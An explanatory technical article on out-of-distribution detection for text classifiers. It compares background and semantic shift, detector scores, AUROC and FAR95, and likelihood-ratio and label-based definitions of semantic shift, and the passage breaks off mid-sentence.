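# Background shift and semantic shift in text: definitions, overlap and effect on detectors

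## How a classifier detects text unlike its training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters because a classifier returns an answer for every input, even when no answer makes sense, and it may give that answer a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give an extreme case in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the network assigned an average probability of 91 per cent to whichever digit it chose.

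Researchers call it semantic shift when text differs from the training data in the content that the labels describe. Background shift, or non-semantic shift, is a change in subject matter, setting or style that leaves the labels applicable. Some texts count as semantic shift under one published definition and background shift under another, so the choice of definition affects which detectors appear to work.

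### From text to decision

Consider a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its developers collect reviews with known labels and adjust a neural network until its outputs match them. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, describe the usual arrangement. A language model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. A final layer turns the embedding into one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$ for class $k$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

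$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

After deployment, four texts arrive that are not ordinary film reviews:

- a book review: "The novel drags in the middle, but the last hundred pages are superb."
- a review in the style of a tweet: "ngl this movie slaps, go see it, 10/10 #filmnight"
- a review with no opinion in it: "The film runs for two hours, is set in Lisbon and opens on Friday."
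- a recipe: "Fold the egg whites into the melted chocolate and chill for four hours."

The classifier has two classes, so each of the four comes out as positive or negative, the recipe included. A detector adds a further possible outcome. It computes a score $S(x)$ for the text and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\gamma\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)<\gamma\end{cases}$$

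The system issues its label if the score reaches the threshold. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) lists what it can do otherwise, which is abstain, ask a person, or gather more information. In the document-processing system that Baran and colleagues have in mind, flagged texts go to a human reviewer. A higher threshold sends the reviewer more texts but lets fewer doubtful labels through.

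Developers rarely know what unfamiliar texts a detector will receive, so they usually set the threshold using familiar ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, typically choose it so that the detector accepts about 95 per cent of ID data. With 1,000 held-out film reviews, $\gamma$ would sit just above the fiftieth-lowest score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same procedure with distances in place of scores, and lets the user set the tolerated share of false alarms. The procedure fixes only the false-alarm rate, which is about one film review in twenty in this example. The number of book reviews or recipes the detector catches depends on where their scores fall.

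### Five scores

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute $S(x)$. For each score below, a higher value means a more familiar text.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p(y=k\mid x)$$

A nearly even split between the label probabilities suggests that the text doesn't closely resemble either the positive or the negative training reviews. With two classes, the score is the higher of the two probabilities, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

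MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8 and 3 give a top probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 4 and −1, although the network's response to the second text is much weaker. The energy score keeps the overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy $E(x)$ from the same logits and use its negative as the score:

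$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=-E(x)=\tau\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is a scaling constant called the temperature, which equals 1 in the simplest case. The score is high when at least one label has a large logit, regardless of how far it exceeds the others. The two texts just mentioned score about 8 and 4. Liu and colleagues show the effect on two images, one ID and one OOD, whose top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99 but whose energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies the score to plant-disease classifiers.

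Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, print the energy formula without the logarithm and with the order reversed, so that large logits would make a text look unlike the training data. Their energy results are close to their MSP results, which suggests that the error is a misprint in the formula, not a mistake in the experiment.

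The perplexity score (PPL) needs no classifier. It comes from a language model, a network that assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Arora and colleagues take GPT-2, a general language model, train it further on the ID texts, and compute for a text of $n$ tokens

$$S_{\text{PPL}}(x)=\exp\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right\}$$

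A text scores high if the model, trained on film reviews, gives high probability to each successive token. For example, if a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001 and the score is its cube root, 0.1.

Arora and colleagues call their score token perplexity, but the name is misleading. Their formula is the exponential of the mean log-likelihood, which is inverse perplexity, so a higher score means more familiar text. Perplexity usually has a minus sign inside the exponential, so it would be 10 in this example, and a higher value means less familiar text. Chen and colleagues use the same quantity as Arora and colleagues but write it as 1/PPL.

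The remaining two scores measure distances between embeddings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes account of how widely the data spread in each direction:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

In this formula $z$ is the embedding of the new text, $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the training texts in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records the spread around those averages. A text is familiar if it lies near the centre of some class, relative to the spread of the training texts. A displacement of 2 along a direction with variance 4 adds only 1 to the squared distance. The same displacement along a direction with variance 0.25 adds 16, because training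 texts hardly ever stray that far that way. (This assumes that the directions vary independently.)

The Mahalanobis score rests on the assumption that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested image embeddings for normality and found that they failed. Their nearest-neighbour score does without the assumption:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert \bar z-\bar z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

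The bar means that each embedding is rescaled to length one, and $\bar z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training embedding. A text is familiar if at least $k$ training texts lie close to it. Using the $k$-th neighbour rather than the first prevents a single unusual training text from making a strange input look ordinary. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for an image dataset with ten classes and $k=200$ for one with a hundred. For text, Chen and colleagues instead average the distances to the ten nearest neighbours.

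Developers can compute both distance scores using embeddings from the language model either before or after it is trained on the sentiment labels. Chen and colleagues compute each score both ways, and the results differ a good deal.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers compare detectors by checking how well each detector's scores separate texts they have labeled ID from texts they have labeled OOD. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID text scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD text.

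Suppose a detector gives three film reviews scores of 0.98, 0.91 and 0.70, a book review 0.85 and a recipe 0.60. If the film reviews are in-distribution (ID) and the other two texts are out-of-distribution (OOD), there are six pairs of one ID text and one OOD text. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the ID text scores higher. The first two film reviews score higher than both OOD texts, and the third scores higher than the recipe but not the book review. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 83 per cent. A detector that scored at random would average 50 per cent, and a perfect one would reach 100.

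AUROC requires no threshold, and Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it is the same whichever group is called positive. But someone must first sort the texts into ID and OOD. If they count the book review as ID because it is a review like the others, there are four pairs, all in the right order. The AUROC rises from 83 to 100 per cent, although the detector and its five scores are unchanged.

An AUROC below 50 per cent means that the detector tends to rank OOD texts as more familiar than ID texts. Arora and colleagues got an AUROC near zero when they scored texts by total log-probability instead of the average per token. Their ID texts were paragraph-length film reviews from IMDB, and their OOD texts were film-review excerpts of a sentence or two from SST-2. Each additional token lowers the total, so the long ID reviews almost always scored below the short OOD excerpts. The PPL score divides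 by $n$ to correct for this effect of length.

A second measure, FAR95 (false alarm rate at 95 per cent recall), is one error rate measured with the other held fixed. Two papers that are important for background shift define it differently. Arora and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 per cent of the OOD texts, and count the ID texts it wrongly flags. Chen and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of the ID texts, and count the OOD texts it wrongly accepts. Lower is better in both cases, but the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

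The two definitions of FAR95 can give very different results for the same detector. Suppose that, of 100 OOD texts, 90 score below every film review and ten score above every film review. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a threshold that keeps 95 per cent of the film reviews lets through only the ten high-scoring OOD texts, so FAR95 is 10 per cent. Under Arora and colleagues' definition, the detector has to catch 95 of the OOD texts, including five of the high-scoring ones. Any threshold high enough to do that also flags every film review, so FAR95 is 100 per cent. The AUROC is 90 per cent whichever definition is used.

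Differing definitions of FAR95 may partly explain a gap between published results for MSP with SST-2 as the ID data and IMDB as the OOD data. Arora and colleagues report an AUROC of 66.2 per cent and a FAR95 of 76.5, while Chen and colleagues report a similar AUROC of 67.9 per cent but a FAR95 of 90.5. The two groups trained their classifiers separately, so the definition need not explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report a measure called FPR95, which matches Chen and colleagues' use of FAR95.

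### Ways for a text to be unfamiliar

Several everyday words describe how texts differ, and their meanings overlap. *Topic* is what a text is about, such as a shipwreck or a divorce. *Domain* is the wider field or source a collection of texts comes from, such as film reviews or hospital notes. *Genre* is a kind of text that people recognise by its purpose and conventional form, such as a review, a recipe or an obituary. *Register* is the language that goes with a situation, so a court judgment and a chat between friends differ in register even when they are about the same theft. *Style* is a person's or group's characteristic way of writing, where other ways would have conveyed much the same thing. *Surface form* is the string of characters, including its spelling, punctuation and length.

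Researchers who build datasets do not always distinguish genre from topic, channel or source. MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that Arora and colleagues use, divides its material into ten "genres". Fiction is a genre, but travel is a topic, telephone is a channel of communication, and Slate is a single magazine.

The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has been used both for texts that fit one of a classifier's classes and for texts that fit none. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on text, they trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB and used product reviews and snippets by professional film critics as OOD data. All of those texts can still be positive or negative. In the same paper, they trained a topic classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts and used posts on the other five as OOD data, so the classifier has no correct label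 for them. The AUROC was 95 and 94 per cent on the two sets of reviews and 75 per cent on the newsgroup posts. The classifiers and data differ too much for this gap to show which kind of text is harder to detect.

The four texts given to the film-review classifier raise the same difficulty. The book review has the same genre as the training data but a different domain. Arora and colleagues use a similar example, comparing IMDB reviews with reviews from the book site GoodReads, where words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" still appear but "book" replaces "movie". The tweet is still about film but differs in register and surface form. The review with no opinion looks the most ordinary of the four because it gives a running time and release date, but neither label fits it. Neither label fits the recipe either, which differs from the training data in topic, genre and vocabulary.

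People may disagree about which of these texts are unfamiliar in meaning. Someone who cares about the labels might pick the recipe and the review with no opinion. Someone who thinks of meaning as what a text is about would pick the recipe and the book review, and might well leave out the review with no opinion because it is about a film like any other.

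## Background as the part of a text that a general model already predicts

One way to decide which changes affect meaning is to compare the predictions of two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which introduced the paired terms "background" and "semantic" to research on OOD detection. They mainly studied bacteria and ran no experiments on text.

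### Why likelihood failed on bacterial DNA

A laboratory can look for an infection by sequencing the DNA in a patient's blood and using a classifier to identify which bacterium each fragment came from. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified. Their paper counts an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if its true class is missing from the training data, as it is for sequences from these unidentified bacteria.

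The training data came from ten genera discovered before 2011, and the OOD test data from sixty genera discovered since the start of 2016. Each fragment was a sequence of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T. The group trained a language model on the known genera to predict each letter from the letters before it, then used the model's likelihood for a fragment as the detector score. The scores of known and unknown bacteria largely overlapped, with an AUROC of 62.6 per cent.

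The cause was GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent across bacteria, and related groups tend to have similar values. The model's likelihood depended heavily on it, so a fragment from an unknown genus could get a high likelihood just because of its GC-content. Something similar could happen with text, since a model trained on film reviews will give fairly high probability to any passage with plenty of "the", "of" and "is" in the usual places.

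### The likelihood ratio

To remove this effect, Ren and colleagues suppose that each position $d$ in an input $x=x_1,\dots,x_D$ has a hidden variable $z_d\in\{B,S\}$. If $z_d=B$, the letter or word there belongs to the background, meaning the general statistics of the population. If $z_d=S$, it belongs to the semantic component, meaning patterns specific to the in-distribution data. Write $x_B$ for all the background positions together and $x_S$ for all the semantic ones. If the two components arise independently, the likelihood factorises:

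$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A detector should use only $p(x_S)$, but nobody observes $z$, and splitting a real input by hand is often impossible. So the group trains two models. The first, $p_\theta$, learns from the in-distribution data. The second, $p_{\theta_0}$, is a background model meant to capture only the general statistics. The score is the logarithm of their ratio, which the factorisation splits into two terms:

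$$\text{LLR}(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}=\log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)}+\log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

Two assumptions make this useful. The first is that both models predict the background equally well, so that $p_\theta(x_B)\approx p_{\theta_0}(x_B)$ and the first term is close to zero. The second is that $p_\theta$ is more sharply peaked on the semantic component, because it learned from data whose patterns were intact. What remains is

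$$\text{LLR}(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

A high value means a familiar input. The result measures how much better the in-distribution model predicts the semantic component than the background model does, rather than the semantic likelihood $p_\theta(x_S)$ that the derivation was meant to find.

For a model that predicts one token at a time, the score is a sum:

$$\text{LLR}(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}$$

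This form doesn't need the independence assumption. Each term is already conditioned on everything earlier in the input, so dividing the terms into background and semantic ones only regroups the sum. It also doesn't require knowing $z_d$, since a position contributes about zero wherever the two models' predictions agree.

The background model has the same architecture as the first model and learns from a randomly altered copy of the same data. The group replaces each letter with a different one with probability $\mu$. A rate between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most of their experiments. These substitutions destroy long patterns much faster than they change the overall proportions of letters. At $\mu=0.2$, a given ten-letter pattern survives intact only about 11 per cent of the time, while a genome with 70 per cent GC-content still has about 65 per cent.

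Dividing by this background model's likelihood raised the AUROC on bacteria from 62.6 to 73.2 per cent, and to 75.5 per cent when the group also penalised large weights in the background model. The best of the other detectors in the comparison reached 69.7 per cent. The gain was much larger on images. With photographs of clothing as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, plain likelihood had an average AUROC of 8.9 per cent, because the digits have more black background, which is easy to predict. The likelihood ratio reached 99.4 per cent.

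For text, Ren and colleagues offered only a suggestion, which was to treat high-frequency stop words such as "the" and "of" as background and the other words as semantic. This fits awkwardly with their definition of OOD. "Film" and "novel" are not stop words, so replacing one with the other changes the semantic component of a review. Yet the review is still positive or negative, and by the paper's definition it is not OOD. The conflict could not show up in the bacterial data, where every OOD fragment came from a new genus. (Arora and colleagues later adapted the split to text by tying it to the label.)

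### A sentence, token by token

Suppose we train one language model on film reviews and a background model on the same reviews with some words randomly replaced. Each model then assigns a probability to every token in the sentence "The film is a triumph." The probabilities below are invented, and the two models' values are the same for four tokens to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Film-review model | Noised-review model | Ratio | Log ratio |
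|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| is | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| triumph | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 2.30 |

The film-review model gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.000012, and the noised-review model gives it 0.0000012. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm, 2.30, comes entirely from "triumph". The first four tokens make up about 59 per cent of the film-review model's log-likelihood of −11.33 but contribute nothing to the ratio.

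"Film" cancels along with "the" and "is". It is still common in the reviews after random replacement, so both models give it a high probability. "Triumph" is rarer and depends more on the surrounding words, which the noise has disturbed, so it cancels less. The procedure therefore treats "film" as background, which the suggestion about stop words would not do.

### Noised sentences in dialogue systems

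Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) describe *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* as the first use of the likelihood ratio for OOD detection in natural language. They applied it to intent classification, in which a digital assistant sorts a request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as setting an alarm or finding a weather forecast. They hoped that a background model would capture "surface-level" features that survive noise, so that dividing by its likelihood would remove the influence of those features.

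Their background model was a small LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. They trained it on requests in which they had replaced each word with probability 0.5. Because the replacements came from a vocabulary instead of four letters, they also had to decide how to pick them. They tried picking words with equal probability, in proportion to their frequency, and in proportion to the square root of their frequency.

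This choice affects what the background model can learn. If a word has frequency $f(w)$ in the original text and the replacement procedure picks it with probability $N(w)$, its frequency after noising with probability $p$ is

$$f'(w)=(1-p)\,f(w)+p\,N(w)$$

Suppose "film" makes up 1 per cent of the words in a set of reviews. Frequency-weighted noise leaves it at 1 per cent, because $N(w)=f(w)$. Uniform noise over a large vocabulary cuts it to about half a per cent when $p=0.5$. A background model trained with uniform noise therefore tends to underpredict "film", so some of the word's influence remains in the ratio.

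Gangal and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For ROSTD, which they built themselves, annotators who had seen examples of the assistant's existing intents wrote about 4,590 requests outside them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Other annotators checked the results. For the existing dataset SNIPS, the group held out some of its seven intents and treated requests with those intents as OOD. The AUROC figures, in per cent, are for an ordinary language model without intent labels:

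| Background model | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain likelihood) | 95.4 | 81.7 |
| Uniform noise | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| Frequency-weighted noise | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Square-root noise | 96.4 | 92.7 |

On ROSTD, two of the three ratios have a lower AUROC than plain likelihood, although the paper claims that ratios always outperform it. All three ratios have a higher error rate than plain likelihood when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the OOD requests. Frequency-weighted noise is the worst choice on ROSTD and the best on SNIPS. The method was more reliable with a generative classifier, which models the text separately for each intent. Adding the square-root background model to this classifier raised the AUROC on ROSTD from 97.4 to 98.2 per cent.

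The difference between the datasets probably reflects how much the ID and OOD requests have in common. In SNIPS, both come from the same collection and probably share much of their phrasing, so removing the shared part helps a lot. The ROSTD annotators wrote new requests on subjects they chose themselves, and plain likelihood already separated most of these from the ID requests.

### A pretrained model as the reference

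A developer who adapts a large language model to a particular kind of text already has two models to compare. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, take the pretrained model, before any adaptation, as the reference. The in-distribution model is a copy of it fine-tuned, or trained further, on the ID texts. They write the ratio the other way up from Ren and colleagues:

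$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value therefore indicates an unfamiliar text. The reference now represents human language in general rather than damaged in-distribution text, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs will at least be meaningful language. Because the fine-tuned copy starts identical to the pretrained model, the two should still agree wherever fine-tuning has had little effect. This makes Ren and colleagues' first assumption more plausible.

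Zhang and colleagues used the Llama-2 and Mistral models. Another group had earlier tried the same ratio with the much smaller GPT-2 and found that it performed worse than a different method. With the larger models, the ratio did well on dialogue. Using the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, it reached an AUROC of 99.4 per cent on ROSTD and 99.5 on SNIPS, compared with 96.5 and 94.2 for plain likelihood. Gangal and colleagues' method reached 98.1 and 95.5 when Zhang and colleagues re-ran it on their own splits of the data.

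On CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 known intents, the ratio reached only 91.5 per cent, while a detector that used the intent labels reached 98.2. Zhang and colleagues think the large number of classes gave the label-based detector more information. Another possible reason is that fine-tuning raises the probability of phrasing common to all requests, which would also raise the probability of an unknown request phrased like a known one.

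The largest improvement may partly reflect text length. With posts from 20 Newsgroups as ID data and short film-review excerpts from SST-2 as OOD data, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.8 per cent and the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 100 per cent. The newsgroup posts are far longer, which lowers their total likelihood. Dividing by a second model's likelihood removes much of this effect, but the log ratio is also a sum over tokens, so length can still affect it. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 per token, a 300-token post gains 30 and a 20-token excerpt gains only 2, which would raise the ratio's AUROC in this comparison. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio also reached 100 per cent against the much longer reviews in IMDB, where plain likelihood reached 75.5 per cent.

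Zhang and colleagues used the ratio to distinguish school maths problems from general-knowledge questions in SQuAD, with a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for mathematics. The AUROC was only 11 per cent. They attribute this to such questions being short and uninformative, but uninformative scores would give an AUROC near 50 per cent. An AUROC of 11 per cent means that fine-tuning had usually improved the model's predictions less on the maths problems than on the general-knowledge questions (or harmed them more), contrary to Ren and colleagues' second assumption. When Zhang's group applied the ratio to the fine-tuned model's answers, conditioned on the questions, the AUROC rose to 69 per cent.

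### The same word as background and as meaning

Different words cancel when the reference is general English instead of noised reviews. The next table adds a general-English reference to the invented example, along with the word "novel" from a second sentence, "The novel is a triumph."

| Word | Film-review model | Noised-review reference | Ratio | General-English reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
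| film | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.002 | 50 |
| novel | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| triumph | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | 10 |

The other three words cancel under both references. With the noised reviews as reference, both sentences score 10, so no threshold can separate them. With general English as reference, the film sentence scores 500 and the book sentence 5, although the film-review model and the sentences are the same. "Film" is background under a reference trained only on film reviews, but semantic under one trained on general English. "Triumph" is semantic under both, but only because both assign it the same low probability. A reference trained on theatre reviews would probably predict it well and cancel it.

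Under this approach, whether a word counts as background depends on the reference model as well as the main one, so the reference has to be specified. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used a reference that needs no training. They compressed each image with an ordinary lossless compressor and treated the compressed length $L(x)$, in bits, as if it came from a model with $p(x)=2^{-L(x)}$. Whatever compresses easily then counts as background. With photographs of objects as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, this raised the AUROC from 8.3 to 95 per cent for one of their models. A typical text compressor would treat repetition as background, so the tenth "film" in a review would count as background much more than the first.

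Small changes to a reference model can matter as much as replacing it. When Ren and colleagues tuned their background model for the clothing photographs, its AUROC against a separate set of OOD images ranged from 35.8 to 79.8 per cent, depending only on the noise rate and the penalty on large weights.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on legitimate text messages and used spam as the OOD data. The ratio of its likelihood to that of the pretrained model had an AUROC of 86.6 per cent, below the 96.0 of plain likelihood. Spammers deliberately misspell words to get past filters. A misspelled word is improbable under both models, so dividing one likelihood by the other removes much of the evidence. When the group fine-tuned the reference model on spam as well, the ratio reached 100 per cent, because the misspellings were now more probable under the reference and no longer cancelled.

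### Defining semantics by contrast

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept this dependence on a second model and base their definition on it. They first argue that low likelihood is not a sound test for OOD data. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data follow one with mean 0 and a much smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The new points cluster around zero, where the training density is highest. Their average log-likelihood exceeds that of the training data by $(1-\varepsilon^2)/2$, or 0.495 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Similarly, a text consisting only of the most predictable phrases in film reviews could have a higher likelihood than real reviews.

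They argue that detection is a choice between the hypothesis that $x$ came from the in-distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and the hypothesis that it came from some other distribution $p_{\text{out}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false alarms misses fewer OOD inputs than one based on the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Developers rarely know $p_{\text{out}}$, so they use a proxy. Ren and colleagues' noised data are one proxy and the compressor is another. Using plain likelihood amounts to using a constant as the proxy, as though every possible string were equally likely under $p_{\text{out}}$.

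Zhang and Wischik find "semantics" too hard to define rigorously on its own, so they propose defining the semantics of $p_{\text{in}}$ as the features that are absent in the proxy distribution. This makes the second model explicit, so two researchers who disagree about whether "film" counts as semantics can see that they have different proxies in mind. However, "film" is only less common in general English, not absent from it, so the definition has to be a matter of degree.

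The lemma also supports the definition less than it seems to. It guarantees the best result only for the true $p_{\text{out}}$, and a poor proxy can make a detector worse than plain likelihood, as the text-message spam showed. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for images. Many detectors designed to improve on likelihood succeed on dataset pairs where likelihood is known to fail. When the group swapped the ID and OOD datasets, so that plain likelihood was nearly perfect, most of these detectors did worse than likelihood. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well a proxy built for one kind of OOD data will work on others.

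A further difficulty is that almost any detector can be described as a likelihood ratio. To include classifiers in their scheme, Zhang and Wischik consider a score based on entropy, $H(y(x))$, which is high when the classifier's probabilities are spread evenly over the labels. They define the proxy as

$$p_{\text{out}}(x)\propto e^{H(y(x))}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

Dividing by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ then gives back $e^{H(y(x))}$, which ranks texts in the same order as the entropy. The same construction works for nearly any other score. Under the entropy proxy, replacing "film" with "novel" is a background change as long as the entropy of the sentiment classifier's output stays the same. The definition can therefore class the word as semantic or background depending on the proxy, and it gives no reason to prefer one proxy to the other.

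The choice of proxy strongly affects which of the four texts sent to the film-review classifier the ratio flags. If the proxy is general English, the ratio should flag the recipe and the book review. It should probably flag the tweet too, because a general model will predict "ngl" and hashtags better than a model of ordinary reviews does. It should accept the review with no opinion, even though neither label fits, because that review is full of words that are more common in film reviews than in other texts.

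If the proxy is instead a collection of film descriptions without opinions, words about film occur in both distributions and cancel, while words of praise and blame remain. The ratio should then flag the review with no opinion and accept the book review. This suits a developer who cares about sentiment, but only because the developer used the labels to choose the proxy. Zhang and Wischik concede that labels "surely capture some sort of useful semantics", and here the labels determine which features count as semantic before either model makes a prediction.

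## Definitions based on the label: correlated features and unseen classes

A likelihood ratio can separate background from meaning without labels, but researchers who build classifiers more often base the distinction on the labels. Some ask whether the changed features carry information about the label, and others ask whether the input belongs to a class the classifier never learned.

### Features that depend on the label

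Arora and colleagues take over Ren and colleagues' split and add the label to it. They write $\phi(x)$ for a numerical representation of a text $x$, and assume that it consists of semantic features $\phi_s(x)$ and background features $\phi_b(x)$, with no feature in both groups:

$$\phi(x)=[\phi_s(x);\,\phi_b(x)]$$

They also assume that the two groups are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other:

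$$p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$$

Two further conditions must hold for every label $y$:

$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y)=p(\phi_b(x))$$

$$p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)\neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

Background features are equally common under every label, while the frequency of semantic features varies with the label. Here $p$ is the true distribution of the data, not a trained model's estimate of it.

Suppose "film" occurs in 60 per cent of positive reviews and 60 per cent of negative ones, while "superb" occurs in 10 per cent of positive reviews and 1 per cent of negative ones. "Film" is then a background feature, because finding it in a review doesn't help predict the label, and "superb" is a semantic feature.

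The first two equations restate Ren and colleagues' assumptions, but the conditions on the label change the meaning of "semantic". Ren and colleagues used it for features specific to the training data, so "film" was semantic when the reference model represented general English. Arora and colleagues use it for features that are informative about the label, so "film" is background in sentiment classification, whatever the reference model. If the classifier instead has to tell film reviews from book reviews, "film" becomes semantic and "superb" probably becomes background.

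A test set shows background shift if its background features are distributed differently from those in the training data, and semantic shift if its semantic features are. Moving from IMDB's film reviews to GoodReads' book reviews is a background shift. For semantic shift, Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to none of its classes.

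Their equations do not require an unseen class, however. The overall distribution of the semantic features is an average over the labels, weighted by how common each label is:

$$p(\phi_s(x))=\sum_y p(y)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid y)$$

This can change because a new label appears, because people express an old label differently, or only because the proportions of the labels change. If half the reviews are positive, "superb" occurs in 5.5 per cent of them. If 80 per cent are positive, it occurs in 8.2 per cent, while "film" stays at 60 per cent. Under the equations, a rise in the share of positive reviews is therefore a semantic shift, even if every review is of a familiar kind. This definition is probably broader than the group intended.

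The equations also describe only collections of texts. A single tweet has no distribution of features to compare with the training data, so its type of shift can only be determined from the dataset it belongs to.

Most real datasets differ from the training data in both groups of features. Arora and colleagues therefore classify each pair of datasets by the "most prominent" type of shift, but they give no way of measuring prominence, which leaves much to judgement. One example is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and labels whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The datasets SNLI and MNLI use all three labels, while RTE merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment". They acknowledge that this changes the semantic information somewhat, but still class RTE as a background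 shift because the change of domain seems larger.

They exclude what they call task shift, where the input was meant for a different task, such as an NLI sentence pair sent to a text classifier. They reason that users usually know what a system is for. This rules out many of the dataset pairs that earlier researchers had used to test detectors.

### When sentiment counts as style

Arora and colleagues cite research on style transfer as a precedent for their split. Style transfer tries to rewrite a sentence in another style while keeping its content. They equate content with semantic features and style with background features. The work they cite, *Style Transfer in Text* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2017), does not fit this comparison well.

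Fu and colleagues train an encoder network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its content. A decoder network then uses those numbers to produce a sentence in the chosen style. To keep style out of the content representation, they add a classifier trained to predict the original style from it, and train the encoder to make the classifier's probabilities as even as possible. With two styles, the encoder has succeeded when the classifier can do no better than give each a probability of 50 per cent.

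The group tried this on two tasks. In one, they converted the titles of academic papers into news headlines and back. In the other, they converted positive reviews into negative ones and back, using 400,000 sentences of each. In the review task, the two "styles" are therefore positive and negative sentiment, and the content is everything else.

For a sentiment classifier, this reverses the correspondence that Arora and colleagues propose. Fu and colleagues treat sentiment as style, but Arora and colleagues' definition makes it semantic. Fu and colleagues' content representation, which the encoder makes as independent of sentiment as it can, meets Arora and colleagues' condition for background features. The correspondence holds better for titles, provided the classifier's labels are subjects such as physics or medicine, because the subject is then semantic and the difference between a paper's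 title and a headline is background.

Fu and colleagues also describe separating style from content in text as an open research problem. Their work is a precedent for trying to split a text into two components, but it gives little reason to assume that texts divide cleanly.

### Labels missing from the training set

Other researchers ignore features and look only at which classes the inputs belong to. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, set out this definition for images. If $\{y\}$ is the set of training labels and $\{\bar y\}$ the set of labels of the new data, there is a semantic shift when the two sets have no member in common:

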